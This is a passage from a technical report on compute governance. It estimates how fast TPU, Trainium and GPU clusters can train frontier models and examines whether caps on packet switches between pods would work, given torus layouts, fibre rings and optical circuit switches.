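Google more than doubled the size of its pods after TPU v4, whose pods had 4,096 chips. Wccftech (2025) gives 8,960 for TPU v5p, the next training chip, and Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* gives 9,216, or 144 cubes, for Ironwood. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives 9,600 for TPU 8t, which Google announced in April 2026.

The cube has hardly changed since TPU v4. Makhija (2025), in *TPU Rack Overview*, counts 96 optical links, 80 copper cables and 64 circuit-board links in an Ironwood rack, the same as in a TPU v4 rack. An Ironwood pod has 144 racks, so inspectors would have 13,824 optical links to check in each pod, compared with 6,144 in a TPU v4 pod.

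Chip performance has grown much faster than the number of chips in a pod. A TPU v4 chip performs up to 275 trillion operations per second, and an Ironwood chip performs 2,307 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic. A whole pod went from 1.1 to 21.3 exaFLOP/s (one exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second), a 19-fold increase with only 2.25 times as many chips. A cap on the number of chips would have lost most of its effect over those three generations.

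Customers could not yet rent TPU 8t in mid-November 2026. In April, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, Vahdat, had promised in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that it would be generally available "later this year". Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still marked the chip "Coming soon" in November, as did Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. Google may already use TPU 8t for its own models, since these notices concern only customers. Ironwood is generally available, and Google Cloud lists slices of up to 9,216 chips, so a customer's job can in principle fill a whole pod.

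### How long one pod would take

A training run's duration is its number of operations divided by the pod's actual speed. An Ironwood pod has a peak of 42.5 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At 40% of the peak, the pod carries out 17 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 1.5 × 10²⁴ per day. A run of 10²⁵ operations would therefore take 6.8 days.

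The 40% utilization is an assumption. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on Nvidia GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic. An Ironwood pod would need 91 days for 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilization, and 54 days at 50%.

| Pod | Arithmetic | Peak (exaFLOP/s) | Days for 10²⁵ | Days for 10²⁶ | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 16-bit | 1.1 | 257 | 2,570 | 12,840 |
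| TPU v5p | 16-bit | 4.1 | 70 | 704 | 3,520 |
| Ironwood | 16-bit | 21.3 | 14 | 136 | 680 |
| Ironwood | 8-bit | 42.5 | 7 | 68 | 340 |
| TPU 8t | 8-bit (estimated) | 60.5 | 5 | 48 | 239 |
| TPU 8t | 4-bit | 121 | 2.4 | 24 | 120 |

A chip can do arithmetic faster on numbers with fewer bits, but the results are less precise. Ironwood is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, and Google Cloud points to training recipes for both. A developer would probably keep some steps in 16-bit, so a real run should fall between the two Ironwood rows. Faster arithmetic also makes it harder to keep the chips supplied with data, so the 40% assumption is more optimistic for the 8-bit row than for the 16-bit row.

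Gupta and Mugazambi give a peak of 12.6 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for each TPU 8t chip. They write that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the throughput of the chip's main calculating unit, so half of that peak is a reasonable estimate for 8-bit. ServeTheHome notes that some functions don't work in 4-bit and that training has to mix precisions, so the last row is a best case.

This also affects Google's claim that a TPU 8t pod has nearly three times the computing performance of an Ironwood pod. The ratio of 121 to 42.5 is 2.8, but it compares 4-bit arithmetic on the new chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the old one. With 8-bit arithmetic on both, the estimated ratio is about 1.4.

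Breakdowns would add a little time. Vahdat gives a target of more than 97% goodput for TPU 8t, which here means the share of time the cluster makes progress on the job. At 97%, a 48-day run would take a day and a half longer.

Memory would not be an obstacle. An Ironwood pod has about 1.9 petabytes of fast memory. Common training methods need roughly 16 bytes per weight to store the weights, gradients and related values, so the pod could hold these for a model with more than 100 trillion weights. Training also produces intermediate results that need space, but a model with a few trillion weights would leave plenty of room for them.

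### Compared with legal thresholds and known models

The European and Californian thresholds determine which developers have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, but they don't forbid larger runs. Operations count equally toward both thresholds at any precision, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic reaches them in half the time on the same chips.

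Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. One Ironwood pod could do that many in 52 days in 16-bit arithmetic or 26 days in 8-bit. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 had taken about 5 × 10²⁶, one of the largest estimates for any model at that time. The pod would need between 11 and 22 months for that, depending on the precision, and a leading model can be out of date within months. Developers may have gone well beyond 5 × 10²⁶ since then.

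A single pod is therefore enough to train a model at the 2024 level, or one somewhat above California's threshold. In a 90-day run, an Ironwood pod could carry out 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic, and a TPU 8t pod about 1.9 × 10²⁶. A cap between pods could help somewhat in preventing runs of 10²⁷ operations, which would take one TPU 8t pod about 16 months, but it would do very little to prevent runs of 10²⁶.

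These figures also understate what a developer with several pods could do without a fast link between them. In reinforcement learning, other pods can produce answers without exchanging gradients. If producing answers took half of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the main Ironwood pod would do only the other half, which would take 170 days in 8-bit arithmetic.

A regulator can also use the table to choose the size of a smaller permitted group. For 10²⁶ operations to take at least a year on Ironwood at 40% of the 8-bit peak, the group could have at most 26 cubes, or 1,664 chips. At the same rate, a single cube would need about 2.7 years for just 10²⁵ operations. The optical circuit switches, unlike packet switches, could create either group.

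### The packet switches between pods

Makhija shows that a run too large for one Ironwood pod has to use the data-centre network, as with TPU v4. Google Cloud gives each Ironwood chip 100 gigabits per second on that network. The chip's direct links can send 4,800 gigabits per second, 48 times as much.

*Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes the network that Google uses between TPU 8t pods. Virgo has two layers of switches and is non-blocking, meaning it has enough capacity for every chip to send at full speed at once. Its several planes are parallel networks with separate controls, so a fault in one does not bring down the others.

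Two layers are enough only because each switch has so many ports. In a standard non-blocking design, two layers of 128-port switches can connect 8,192 devices, and connecting more than 130,000 would require about 520 ports per switch. Google's layout may differ from the standard one, but the calculation shows why Siman-Tov and Singh emphasise the number of ports per switch.

Each TPU 8t chip has 400 gigabits per second for this network and 19.2 terabits per second for its direct links, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026). The 19.2 terabits is twice Ironwood's total for both directions together, so a chip can send 9.6 terabits per second over its direct links. If the 400 gigabits apply to each direction, as is usual for network cards, the direct links are 24 times as fast as the network, compared with 48 times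 in Ironwood. Virgo has therefore roughly halved the gap between the speeds inside and outside a pod, and a cap on it would take away more than a cap on the older network.

In Google's documents, Siman-Tov and Singh write that Virgo can link 134,000 TPU 8t chips, and Gupta and Mugazambi write "over 134,000". The more precise figure of 134,400 that often appears comes from posts by SemiAnalysis, reproduced by the news aggregator PulseAugur. The posts describe 14 pods of 9,600 chips each, which gives that total. This is consistent with Google's figures, since 13 pods would have only 124,800 chips.

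The bandwidth figures match less closely. Google says Virgo has a bisection bandwidth of up to 47 petabits per second, which is about 350 gigabits per second for each of 134,400 chips. If each chip could send 400 gigabits per second across the middle of the network, the total for both directions would be 53.8 petabits per second.

A strict cap in Virgo's switches would reduce the largest set of chips with fast links from 14 pods (134,400 chips) to one (9,600). A training run of 10²⁷ operations in 8-bit arithmetic would then take 478 days instead of about 34. This assumes that 14 pods are 14 times as fast as one. Google claims "near-linear" scaling, so the real speedup should be slightly smaller.

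The cap would also have to cover Google's older network, Jupiter. The TPU 8t racks connect to it for storage and general computing, and Siman-Tov and Singh write that Google also uses it to spread very large training runs over several sites. Google Cloud says Virgo can also extend across several data centres. Gupta and Mugazambi say that a single training cluster can exceed one million chips when it uses both networks and Google's training software. That would be more than 104 pods, so a complete cap could have an effect much larger than 14-fold. They describe what the system can do and don't name a model that Google has trained on a million chips.

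If the cap omitted one of Virgo's planes, pods would still have a fast route between them. Measuring the traffic should be easier than covering every route, because Google already monitors its network at sub-millisecond intervals to find congestion.

A cap around a whole pod is also weaker because the pod is so large. Scher and Thiergart's limit of one megabit per second was for 128 GPUs. A group of 9,600 chips can serve at least 75 times as many users, so it would need at least 75 megabits (9.4 megabytes) per second. But the amount of gradient data depends on the size of the model, not the number of chips.

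Suppose 14 pods train a model with one trillion weights. The gradients take up two terabytes at two bytes each, and in a ring all-reduce every pod has to send 3.7 terabytes. This takes 4.6 days at 9.4 megabytes per second, or about 66 minutes with the hundredfold compression that Scher and Thiergart consider possible. A developer could work within that limit by letting each pod train alone and combining the results once a day. A cap on traffic between pods would therefore stop ordinary training across pods but not low-communication training, which is less efficient but improving.

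The same rule would affect Nvidia's customers far more. If packet switches outside the fastest network had to enforce the cap, the largest uncapped group would be 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack and 9,600 chips in a TPU 8t pod. The difference in speed between the chips is far smaller than this 133-fold difference in group size. A developer under such a rule would have a good reason to move to TPUs, which Google now sells more widely. Vahdat (2026) reports in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that TPUs have nearly 100 customers, including frontier laboratories, and that customers can install the chips in their own data centres.

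### What developers have disclosed

The disclosed runs suggest that Google's largest models already depend on packet switches. PaLM's training spanned two pods, and Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a run on several TPU v5p pods, each with 8,960 chips, in more than one data centre. Each pod worked on its own share of the examples, so the pods had to exchange gradients. They did this over Google's packet-switched data-centre network, which TPUs used before Virgo, according to ServeTheHome.

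The Gemini 2.5 report gives neither the number of pods nor the number of operations, so it doesn't show how long training would have taken on one pod. A TPU v5p pod would take 70 days for 10²⁵ operations and nearly two years for 10²⁶. If Gemini 2.5 took more than about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, training it on one such pod would have taken at least 11 months or so. The same run would take about a tenth as long on an Ironwood pod with 8-bit arithmetic. A model that needed several pods in 2025 might therefore be trained on one pod two years later.

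In 2024, Apple reported training a language model for its own products on 8,192 TPU v4 chips, arranged in eight slices of 1,024, with the data-centre network connecting the slices. It used only data parallelism between slices, because that network was much slower than the links inside a slice. A cap in the packet switches would have limited Apple to separate slices of 1,024 chips, or at most a full pod of 4,096.

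Amazon's largest Trainium2 torus is a 64-chip UltraServer, which AWS rates at 83.2 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, about one five-hundredth of an Ironwood pod. At 40% of that peak, 10²⁵ operations would take 9.5 years. Any frontier model trained on Trainium2 must therefore have used many UltraServers exchanging data through Amazon's Ethernet switches, even if its developer has said nothing about the run. Patel and colleagues reported a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, but that total doesn't show how many chips trained any particular Claude model, since the same chips can also run finished models.

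### Joining pods without packet switches

Developers facing a compute limit in these switches might try to connect pods without them. Google did something similar on a smaller scale when it wired four TPU v3 pods into one grid. With enough fibre, it could in principle extend the TPU 8t torus in the same way.

If Google joined the 134,400 chips of 14 pods into a single 40×56×60 torus, the farthest chips would be 78 hops apart, compared with 32 in one 20×20×24 pod. The bisection bandwidth would be 4,480 links, or one for every 30 chips, compared with one for every 12 in a single pod. An optical circuit switch with 136 ports on each side could not connect to all 2,100 cubes in the torus, so Google would have to make part of the wiring permanent or use several layers of optical switches. It would then lose some of its ability to replace a failed cube with any other.

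A simpler design would keep the pods separate and connect them only for the all-reduce. For the model with one trillion weights, it would work as follows:

1. The chips in each pod add up their gradients over the torus. Each chip ends up with its pod's total for one part in 9,600 of the weights, which is about 208 megabytes.
2. Each chip combines its part with those of the 13 chips in the same position in the other pods. These 14 chips form a ring, and each sends 387 megabytes to the next one.
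3. The chips share the finished totals within their own pods.

At 400 gigabits per second, the second step takes about eight milliseconds, plus a short delay for each of its 26 transfers. Virgo would not be faster, because each chip would send the same data through the same connection. A chip in this design always sends to the same neighbour, so it needs no switch. Google could connect the pods with 9,600 separate rings of plain fibre, 134,400 fibre links in all. Amazon joins the four servers of an UltraServer in the same way.

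Google would have to link each chip to two other chips instead of to switches. The rings would also be fragile, because a broken link would interrupt one of them and the whole run would wait for that ring's share of the gradients. Optical circuit switches between the pods could solve part of this problem by routing the light past a failed pod. They would have to reconfigure only a few times during a run, so their slowness in doing so would matter little.

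The fixed rings would suit data parallelism, which is how Google and Apple say they have divided work between pods and slices. They would be a poor replacement for Virgo if a developer wanted to spread one model's experts over several pods, because any chip might then need to send data to any other. Virgo also lets Google assign pods to different jobs from day to day, a flexibility that a public cloud provider would be reluctant to give up.

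A developer training one large model could accept those losses if the alternative were a single pod. The rings would need no packet switches outside the chips, so a rule that restricted only those switches would not stop a developer from using the rings.

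## What performance is lost without packet switches

A torus performs almost as well as a packet-switched network in an all-reduce but much worse in an all-to-all. In an all-to-all, each chip can use at most a third of its link capacity in a 64-chip torus and a twelfth in a 4,096-chip torus.

The effect on a whole training run depends on the model. A dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, makes little use of all-to-all communication. A mixture-of-experts model needs two all-to-all exchanges in every layer that contains experts, one to send tokens to the experts and one to return the results.

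### The limit on an all-to-all

Jouppi and colleagues explain that the difference arises because the speed at which each chip can send data limits an all-reduce, while the network's bisection bandwidth limits an all-to-all.

The second limit comes from counting the links severed when a torus with k chips along each side is cut in half at right angles to one axis. The cut breaks each of the k² rings along that axis in two places, so it severs 2k² links. For k = 16, this gives the 512 links mentioned earlier.

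Now suppose every chip sends data at a rate r, divided equally among all the chips. Each half of the torus has k³/2 chips, and half of what they send is for the other half. The traffic across the cut is therefore k³r/4 in each direction. If one link carries b in each direction, the severed links could carry 2k²b. The traffic cannot exceed that capacity:

k³r/4 ≤ 2k²b, so r ≤ 8b/k

A chip with six links can send 6b in total. With four chips along each side of the torus, the limit is 2b, or a third of the total. With 16, it is b/2, or a twelfth. At TPU v4's link speed, a chip could send at most 100 of its total 300 gigabytes per second in the smaller torus and 25 in the larger one.

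The average path of 12 links in the 4,096-chip torus gives the same result, because each byte uses capacity on 12 links instead of one.

If the sides of the torus differ, k is the longest side.

| Torus | Chips | Links across the middle | All-to-all limit per chip | Share of port capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4×4 | 64 | 32 | 2b | 1/3 |
| 8×8×8 | 512 | 128 | b | 1/6 |
| 16×16×16 | 4,096 | 512 | b/2 | 1/12 |
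| 20×20×24 (TPU 8t pod) | 9,600 | 800 | b/3 | 1/18 |

In the last row, a chip with 9.6 terabits per second of direct link bandwidth could send only about 530 gigabits per second in an all-to-all across the whole pod. That is just a third more than the 400 gigabits per second that each chip gets from the packet-switched Virgo network, although the direct links are 24 times as fast.

The gap between a torus and a fat-tree widens as the cluster grows. A three-dimensional torus with eight times as many chips has only four times as many links across the middle, so each chip's share halves. In a fat-tree without bottlenecks, capacity across the middle grows in proportion to the number of chips.

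An all-reduce avoids this limit, but a torus can slow it in another way. Each chip has six links, two along each axis, so if a developer assigns data parallelism to one axis, the all-reduce can use only two of them. A chip connected to a packet switch can use all its network capacity for whichever exchange is under way. *ACOS* (2026), a study of networks built from cheap optical switches, modelled training on 64 GPUs and found the torus consistently slower for this reason. When an all-reduce covers the whole torus, a developer can avoid the problem by splitting the data into three parts and starting each along a different axis.

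### Twisting the torus

Google can recover some of the lost all-to-all performance by changing the links that close the rings. In a twisted torus, some of these links lead to a different row, halfway along the longer side, instead of back to the same row, so a packet can travel along two axes at once. The optical circuit switches can make this change without anyone moving a cable.

Jouppi and colleagues measured all-to-all exchanges and found that twisting raised throughput by a factor of 1.63 in a 4×4×8 torus and 1.31 in a 4×8×8 torus. Google's users chose a twisted torus for 28% of all slices in the one-day sample of TPU v4 jobs.

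Twisting at most doubles bisection bandwidth, according to *RailX* (2025), which proposes a different network for very large training runs. It also works only for shapes whose longer sides are twice the length of the shorter ones, so it does not help a 16×16×16 torus.

### The same model on both kinds of network

No published test appears to compare the same model on the same chips in a torus and a packet-switched network. The closest is a calculation in *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026), which modelled DeepSeek-V3 on clusters of Nvidia H100 GPUs. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each expert layer. Each GPU could send 450 gigabytes per second in either network. The torus split that capacity among six links of 75 gigabytes per second.

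For large messages, an all-to-all took about three times as long in a 4×4×4 torus as in the switched network, and about six times as long in an 8×8×4 torus. The 8b/k limit predicts these ratios.

The effect on the whole service was often much smaller, because chips can calculate while they exchange data. The software splits users' requests into two batches and processes one while the other's data is in transit. As long as the calculation takes longer than the transfer, a slower network doesn't slow the service. When the service had at least 40 milliseconds to produce each token, the torus performed about as well as the switched network. With only 15 milliseconds and short texts, the batches were too small for this method to help, and the switched network was clearly faster.

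Choi and colleagues also varied the speed of the links. For short texts and the longer time limits, throughput stopped improving at 150 gigabytes per second per GPU in the switched network and at 450 in the torus. An operator could therefore match the switched network by giving each chip in the torus three times the link capacity. The torus could still be cheaper, because switches are expensive. Across all their scenarios, networks without switches delivered 20.6% to 56.2% more throughput for the same cost.

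Choi and colleagues checked their predictions against real clusters and found errors below 10%, but all of those clusters used packet switches. Their results also concern running a finished model, and training has a different mix of traffic. One result that does carry over is for a limit of 100 milliseconds per token, which they use to represent generating training data and reinforcement learning from human feedback. A torus would therefore lose little in the part of reinforcement learning that produces answers.

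The loss could grow as chips improve. Choi and colleagues expect Nvidia's Rubin GPUs to have 4.5 times the H100's 8-bit computing speed and 6.6 times its memory bandwidth, but only four times its link capacity. It would then be harder to finish transfers while the chips are still calculating. In some cases, a torus would need twice Rubin's planned link capacity to match a switched network.

For training, the evidence comes from simulations of somewhat different networks. In *ACOS*, mixture-of-experts models lost more speed than dense ones, both in the torus and in the study's own optical design. Qwen-2 lost more than Mixtral because it does less calculation per byte exchanged and sends each token to eight experts instead of two. *MixNet* (2025) simulated a network that combines packet switches with optical circuits and changes the circuits during training to follow the heaviest traffic. This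 network was nearly as fast as a fat-tree and, on average, 1.5 times as fast as TopoOpt, an earlier design with fixed circuits. Although TopoOpt isn't a torus, the result gives some idea of how much speed can be lost with fixed connections.

The torus performed better in two comparisons by Google, though neither isolates the effect of the layout. Jouppi and colleagues simulated a TPU v4 machine in which InfiniBand switches joined groups of eight chips. An all-reduce was 1.8 to 2.4 times slower than in the torus, and an all-to-all was 1.2 to 2.4 times slower. They estimated that a whole training run might be only about 10% slower. Each InfiniBand link carried 200 gigabits per second, while each of a TPU's six direct links carried 400. The torus had far more total capacity, which compensated for its longer paths.

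The other comparison, from the MLPerf benchmarks, used real machines. About 4,000 TPU v4 chips trained the language model BERT 1.15 times as fast as about 4,000 Nvidia A100s, and the image model ResNet 1.67 times as fast. The A100 has the higher peak speed, so the torus did not prevent good performance. However, the machines differed in chips and software as well as networks, and both models are small and dense by current standards.

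The three-dimensional torus in Google's TPU v4 had two to four times the bisection bandwidth of TPU v3's two-dimensional torus. Recommendation models rely heavily on all-to-all exchanges, and Jouppi and colleagues report that the extra bandwidth sped up the part of the work that depends on those exchanges by 1.1 to 2.0 times. Other bottlenecks kept the speedup from matching the increase in bandwidth.

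### Amazon's change from a torus to switches

Amazon dropped the torus as its main design when it moved from Trainium2 to Trainium3. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* describes 64-chip and 144-chip versions of the new UltraServer, both of which use a packet switch called NeuronSwitch. AWS says it made the change because mixture-of-experts models need efficient all-to-all exchanges and because running trained models requires very short delays.

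Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) write in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* that a torus reaches its bandwidth limits as messages grow from 16 kilobytes to one megabyte. For dense models, they see little performance advantage in switches, which also make the system more expensive.

| | Trainium2 UltraServer | Trainium3, 64 chips | Trainium3, 144 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 4×4×4 torus | Switches and direct links | Two levels of switches, with direct links between racks |
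| Packet switches in the fast network (first version) | None | 32 | 368 |
| Link capacity per chip, each direction | 640 GB/s | About 1,150 GB/s | About 1,150 GB/s |
| Peak 8-bit performance | 83 petaFLOP/s | 161 petaFLOP/s | 362 petaFLOP/s |

In the 64-chip version, each of two racks holds 32 chips and 16 switches. The first switches have only 20 ports, so each chip connects to eight of the 16. Chips attached to the same switches are one switch apart. A message to any other chip must also pass through a neighbouring chip, and some messages between racks take three hops.

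The 144-chip version has small switches on every tray of four chips and 40 larger ones in the middle of each rack. With the initial switches, its longest path is four hops. AWS calls both versions "all-to-all", but Patel and colleagues point out that the initial switches have too few ports to connect every pair of chips without extra hops. Amazon plans to replace them with larger ones.

AWS's performance figures give little evidence of how much the switches help. *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) claims up to 4.4 times the performance of a Trainium2 UltraServer, which matches the ratio of peak 8-bit performance, 362 to 83. The Trainium3 system reaches that ratio with 2.25 times as many chips, each 1.94 times as fast. The network contributes only by allowing more chips in one system.

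AWS also credits NeuronSwitch with doubling the bandwidth between chips. Patel and colleagues attribute the increase to the links, which use a newer version of PCIe that carries twice as much data per lane. A torus built with the same links would have gained just as much.

A third claim is closer to a useful test. Electronic Specifier's *Key features of AWS’ new AI chip, Trainium3* reports that Trainium3 delivers about three times the throughput per chip and four times faster responses than Trainium2 when running GPT-OSS, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. Each Trainium3 chip has 1.9 times the 8-bit computing speed and 1.7 times the memory bandwidth of a Trainium2 chip. Neither increase alone explains a threefold gain, so the network may have contributed, but faster links, larger memory and better software could also account for the rest.

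Amazon similarly reports a delay of just under 10 microseconds between chips, but does not separate the effect of the switches from that of the other improvements.

Patel and colleagues say Amazon also planned to offer Trainium3 in the older torus layouts, although they expected most chips to go into switched systems. It should therefore be possible to train one model on 64 Trainium3 chips in each layout, which would be a fairer test of what the switches contribute.

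Amazon seems likely to stay with switches. Patel and colleagues expected its next chip, Trainium4, to use either UALink or Nvidia's NVLink, both of which work with packet switches. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* reports that the first Trainium4 UltraServers should start operating in the second half of 2027.

The change puts packet switches inside the fast network, where Trainium2 had none, so a regulator could place a cap there. But the cap would not cover every link. In the 64-chip version, each chip has 144 active lanes, of which 64 lead to the switches, 64 to the other chip on the same tray, and 16 to a chip in the second rack. Even if a regulator shut down every switch, each chip would still be linked directly to two others. An operator could in principle join the chips into a long ring by moving the cables between racks, if the software allowed it. The slowest links in the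 ring would carry 128 gigabytes per second, which is fast enough for an all-reduce.

### Shorter paths without packet switches

Google found another way to improve all-to-all exchanges. TPU 8i, its chip for running finished models, uses a layout called Boardfly, which has direct links and optical circuit switches but no separate packet switches. Gupta and Mugazambi describe three levels:

1. Four chips on a tray connect to one another. The tray has 16 links to the outside.
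2. Eight trays form a group of 32 chips. Copper cables connect every tray to each of the other seven and use 11 of the tray's 16 outside links.
3. Up to 36 groups form a pod of 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active at once. Each tray has five links left, so a group has 40, enough for a direct connection to each of the other 35 groups. These connections run through optical circuit switches.

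A message between the two most distant chips takes seven hops. It first crosses the sender's tray, follows a cable to another tray, and crosses that tray to reach the optical link. The fourth hop is the optical link to the destination group, where the message crosses one tray, follows a copper cable to another, and crosses that tray to the receiving chip.

In an 8×8×16 torus, which also has 1,024 chips, the longest path is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Boardfly therefore shortens the longest path by 56%. Gupta and Mugazambi claim up to 50% better latency for workloads with heavy communication. This is Google's own figure, and it is a maximum, so a typical model may gain less.

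Boardfly should also raise the limit on an all-to-all. With 32 active groups and one link between each pair, cutting the pod in half would sever 16 × 16 = 256 links, compared with 128 in the torus. If the links were equally fast, each chip could send twice as much.

Like Boardfly, a full mesh is a direct layout with short paths. Each chip has a direct link to every other chip in its row along all three axes. Choi and colleagues also modelled this layout, and Huawei uses a related design. For 64 chips with equal total link capacity, an all-to-all took 2.25 times as long in the full mesh as in a switched network, and three times as long in the torus. The full mesh also gave the best performance for its cost, but it needs more cables. A chip in a 4×4×4 mesh needs nine links instead of the torus's six, and one in an 8×8×4 mesh needs 17.

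These designs weaken the argument that mixture-of-experts models will make packet switches indispensable. But a Boardfly pod is much smaller than Google's largest torus. Google kept the torus for TPU 8t, and Gupta and Mugazambi describe it as highly efficient for the exchanges between neighbouring chips that are typical of dense training. Because Boardfly relies on optical switches, a regulator could also divide a pod at those switches into groups of 32 chips.

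### What an operator under a cap would accept

As a rough example, suppose each training step in a packet-switched network spends 20% of its time waiting for all-to-all exchanges. If these exchanges take three times as long in a torus, the step takes 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.4 times as long. The table assumes equal link capacity per chip and no further overlap between calculation and communication.

| Share of time spent waiting with switches | All-to-all 3 times slower | 6 times slower | 12 times slower |
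|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 40% | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

A developer could usually avoid the limit in the last column, which applies when experts are spread over all 4,096 chips of a 16×16×16 torus. *MixNet*, for example, simulated DeepSeek-R1 with its experts divided among groups of 64. In a large torus, such a group could occupy one of Google's cubes. But a cube within a larger torus has no closing links of its own, so 16 links cross its middle instead of 32. The limit falls to a sixth of port capacity, which makes the middle column the most realistic.

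Better planning can recover some of the loss. Jouppi and colleagues report that a language model on 512 TPU v4 chips trained 2.3 times as fast after they changed the torus shape and the division of work that a novice had chosen. For GPT-3, improving on an expert's layout gave a 1.2-fold gain. A developer could also train a dense model, which largely avoids the all-to-all but usually needs more computation to reach the same quality.

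Judging by Google's own models, the loss seems tolerable. Google trained Gemini 2.5, a family of mixture-of-experts models, on TPU v5p pods. It has kept this type of network for training, though it could have built a different one.

A cloud provider that sells fast answers from mixture-of-experts models has good commercial reasons to pay for switches, as Amazon did. An operator facing a cap may have to choose between a torus and a much smaller cluster. An Ironwood pod has 144 times as many chips as a permitted group of 64. Even if all-to-all exchanges tripled the time of every training step, the pod would do 48 times as much work as the group. If steps took twice as long as normal, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic would take about 136 days on one pod instead of 68.

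The loss of performance would therefore discourage ordinary buyers from choosing a torus more than it would stop a determined developer. A cap in packet switches could even lead Amazon to reverse its choice. If every NeuronSwitch had a built-in limit, customers who wanted to train large models would have a reason to ask for Trainium3 in a torus instead.

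## Who can obtain the parts for switchless fabrics

A large fabric without packet switches needs chips with ports for connecting to several neighbouring chips, fibres or optical circuit switches to join the racks, and software that fits a training job to the layout. Google designs all of these itself. Other companies can buy optical switches and write much of the software, but few manufacturers make large numbers of chips that can connect directly to each other, and those manufacturers choose their customers. Nvidia sells its GPUs more widely, but the GPUs' fastest ports usually connect to packet switches.

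### GPUs with direct links

A chip in a three-dimensional torus needs links to six neighbours and circuitry that forwards packets for other chips. Many GPUs have enough links, but manufacturers use them up inside one server.

In Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 server, each GPU has 18 fast links, all of which run to NVSwitches in the same server. Nvidia also designed a smaller board on which four H100s connect directly to one another. AMD's MI300X servers have no switches between their eight GPUs, because each GPU has a link to each of the other seven. Intel's Gaudi 3 chips are connected in much the same way, but over Ethernet. Of each chip's 24 ports, 21 lead to the other seven chips in the server and three lead outside.

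These servers link every chip directly to every other, so no chip has to forward data, and they don't show whether the chips could do so in a larger grid. Nvidia's older V100 was closer to a torus chip. In one common server, each of the eight V100s had direct links to only four others, so data for the remaining three had to pass through another GPU or take the slower PCIe connection. *InfinitePOD* (Shou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups the V100 with TPU v3, Trainium and Tesla's Dojo as designs that send traffic through the chips themselves. A GPU can do this in software by storing the data and sending it on, but unlike a TPU's built-in switch, this method uses memory bandwidth.

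| Chip | Direct neighbours | Chips joined without separate packet switches | Forwarding for other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 6 | 4,096 | In hardware |
| Trainium2 | 6 | 64 | Yes |
| Nvidia V100 | 4 | 8 | Yes, according to Shou and colleagues |
| AMD MI300X | 7 | 8 | Not needed |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 7 | 8 | Not needed |
| Nvidia H100 | 3 on the four-GPU board, none in the eight-GPU server | 4 | Not needed |

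To extend a GPU's fastest links beyond the server, an operator would have to redesign the board that carries the GPUs. Shou and colleagues connected 32 GPUs in a ring across several servers, but they used experimental GPUs with 96 PCIe lanes for links between servers.

### Rings of ordinary GPU servers

An operator with ordinary GPU servers could instead leave the GPUs' own links unchanged and run cables directly between the network cards of neighbouring servers. An H100 server usually has eight network cards, each running at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second.

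Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B shows how much this could achieve. Meta used up to 16,384 GPUs in 2,048 servers. Each copy of the model occupied a pipeline of 16 servers, and there were 128 copies. An operator could cable the same servers into a 16×128 grid, with two cards leading to each of a server's four neighbours. Training would then work as follows:

1. Along the short axis, each server passes its results to the next server in the pipeline.
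2. Along the long axis, the 128 servers that hold the same layers form a ring. Each has a sixteenth of the gradients, about 51 gigabytes, and has to send about 100 gigabytes in a ring all-reduce.
3. Four of the server's cards belong to the ring, two in each direction. Together they send 200 gigabytes per second, so the exchange takes about half a second.

A training step took an estimated 6.2 seconds, so the exchange would cause little delay. Servers would exchange data only with their neighbours, so none would have to forward packets for others. The NVSwitches inside each server would remain, but a cap in the switches between servers would have no effect. Scher and Thiergart's boundary limit could still work.

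The grid would suit a dense model of a known size and little else, and it would be fragile. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If each one required an hour of recabling, the cluster would be idle for about a quarter of the time. Optical circuit switches would avoid most of the recabling by connecting a spare server in place of a failed one.

### Optical circuit switches on the market

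Operators no longer have to design their own optical circuit switches, as Google did. In March 2025, Lumentum, a US maker of optical parts, announced that several large cloud companies were testing samples of its R300 switch and that general sales would start in the second half of the year. It added a smaller model, the R64, in September. Lumentum's *Optical Circuit Switches* lists 300×300 ports for the R300 and 64×64 for the R64. Both use movable mirrors, as Google's Palomar switch does.

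Lumentum (2026) states in conference slides that the R300 can handle 300 links with a separate fibre for each direction, or 600 links that carry both directions on one fibre. In Google's wiring plan, each switch receives two links from every cube. By port count alone, 48 R300s could therefore connect 150 cubes with two-fibre links, for a total of 9,600 chips, the size of a TPU 8t pod. The grid of GPU servers has 16,384 network ports, so it would need at least 55 R300s.

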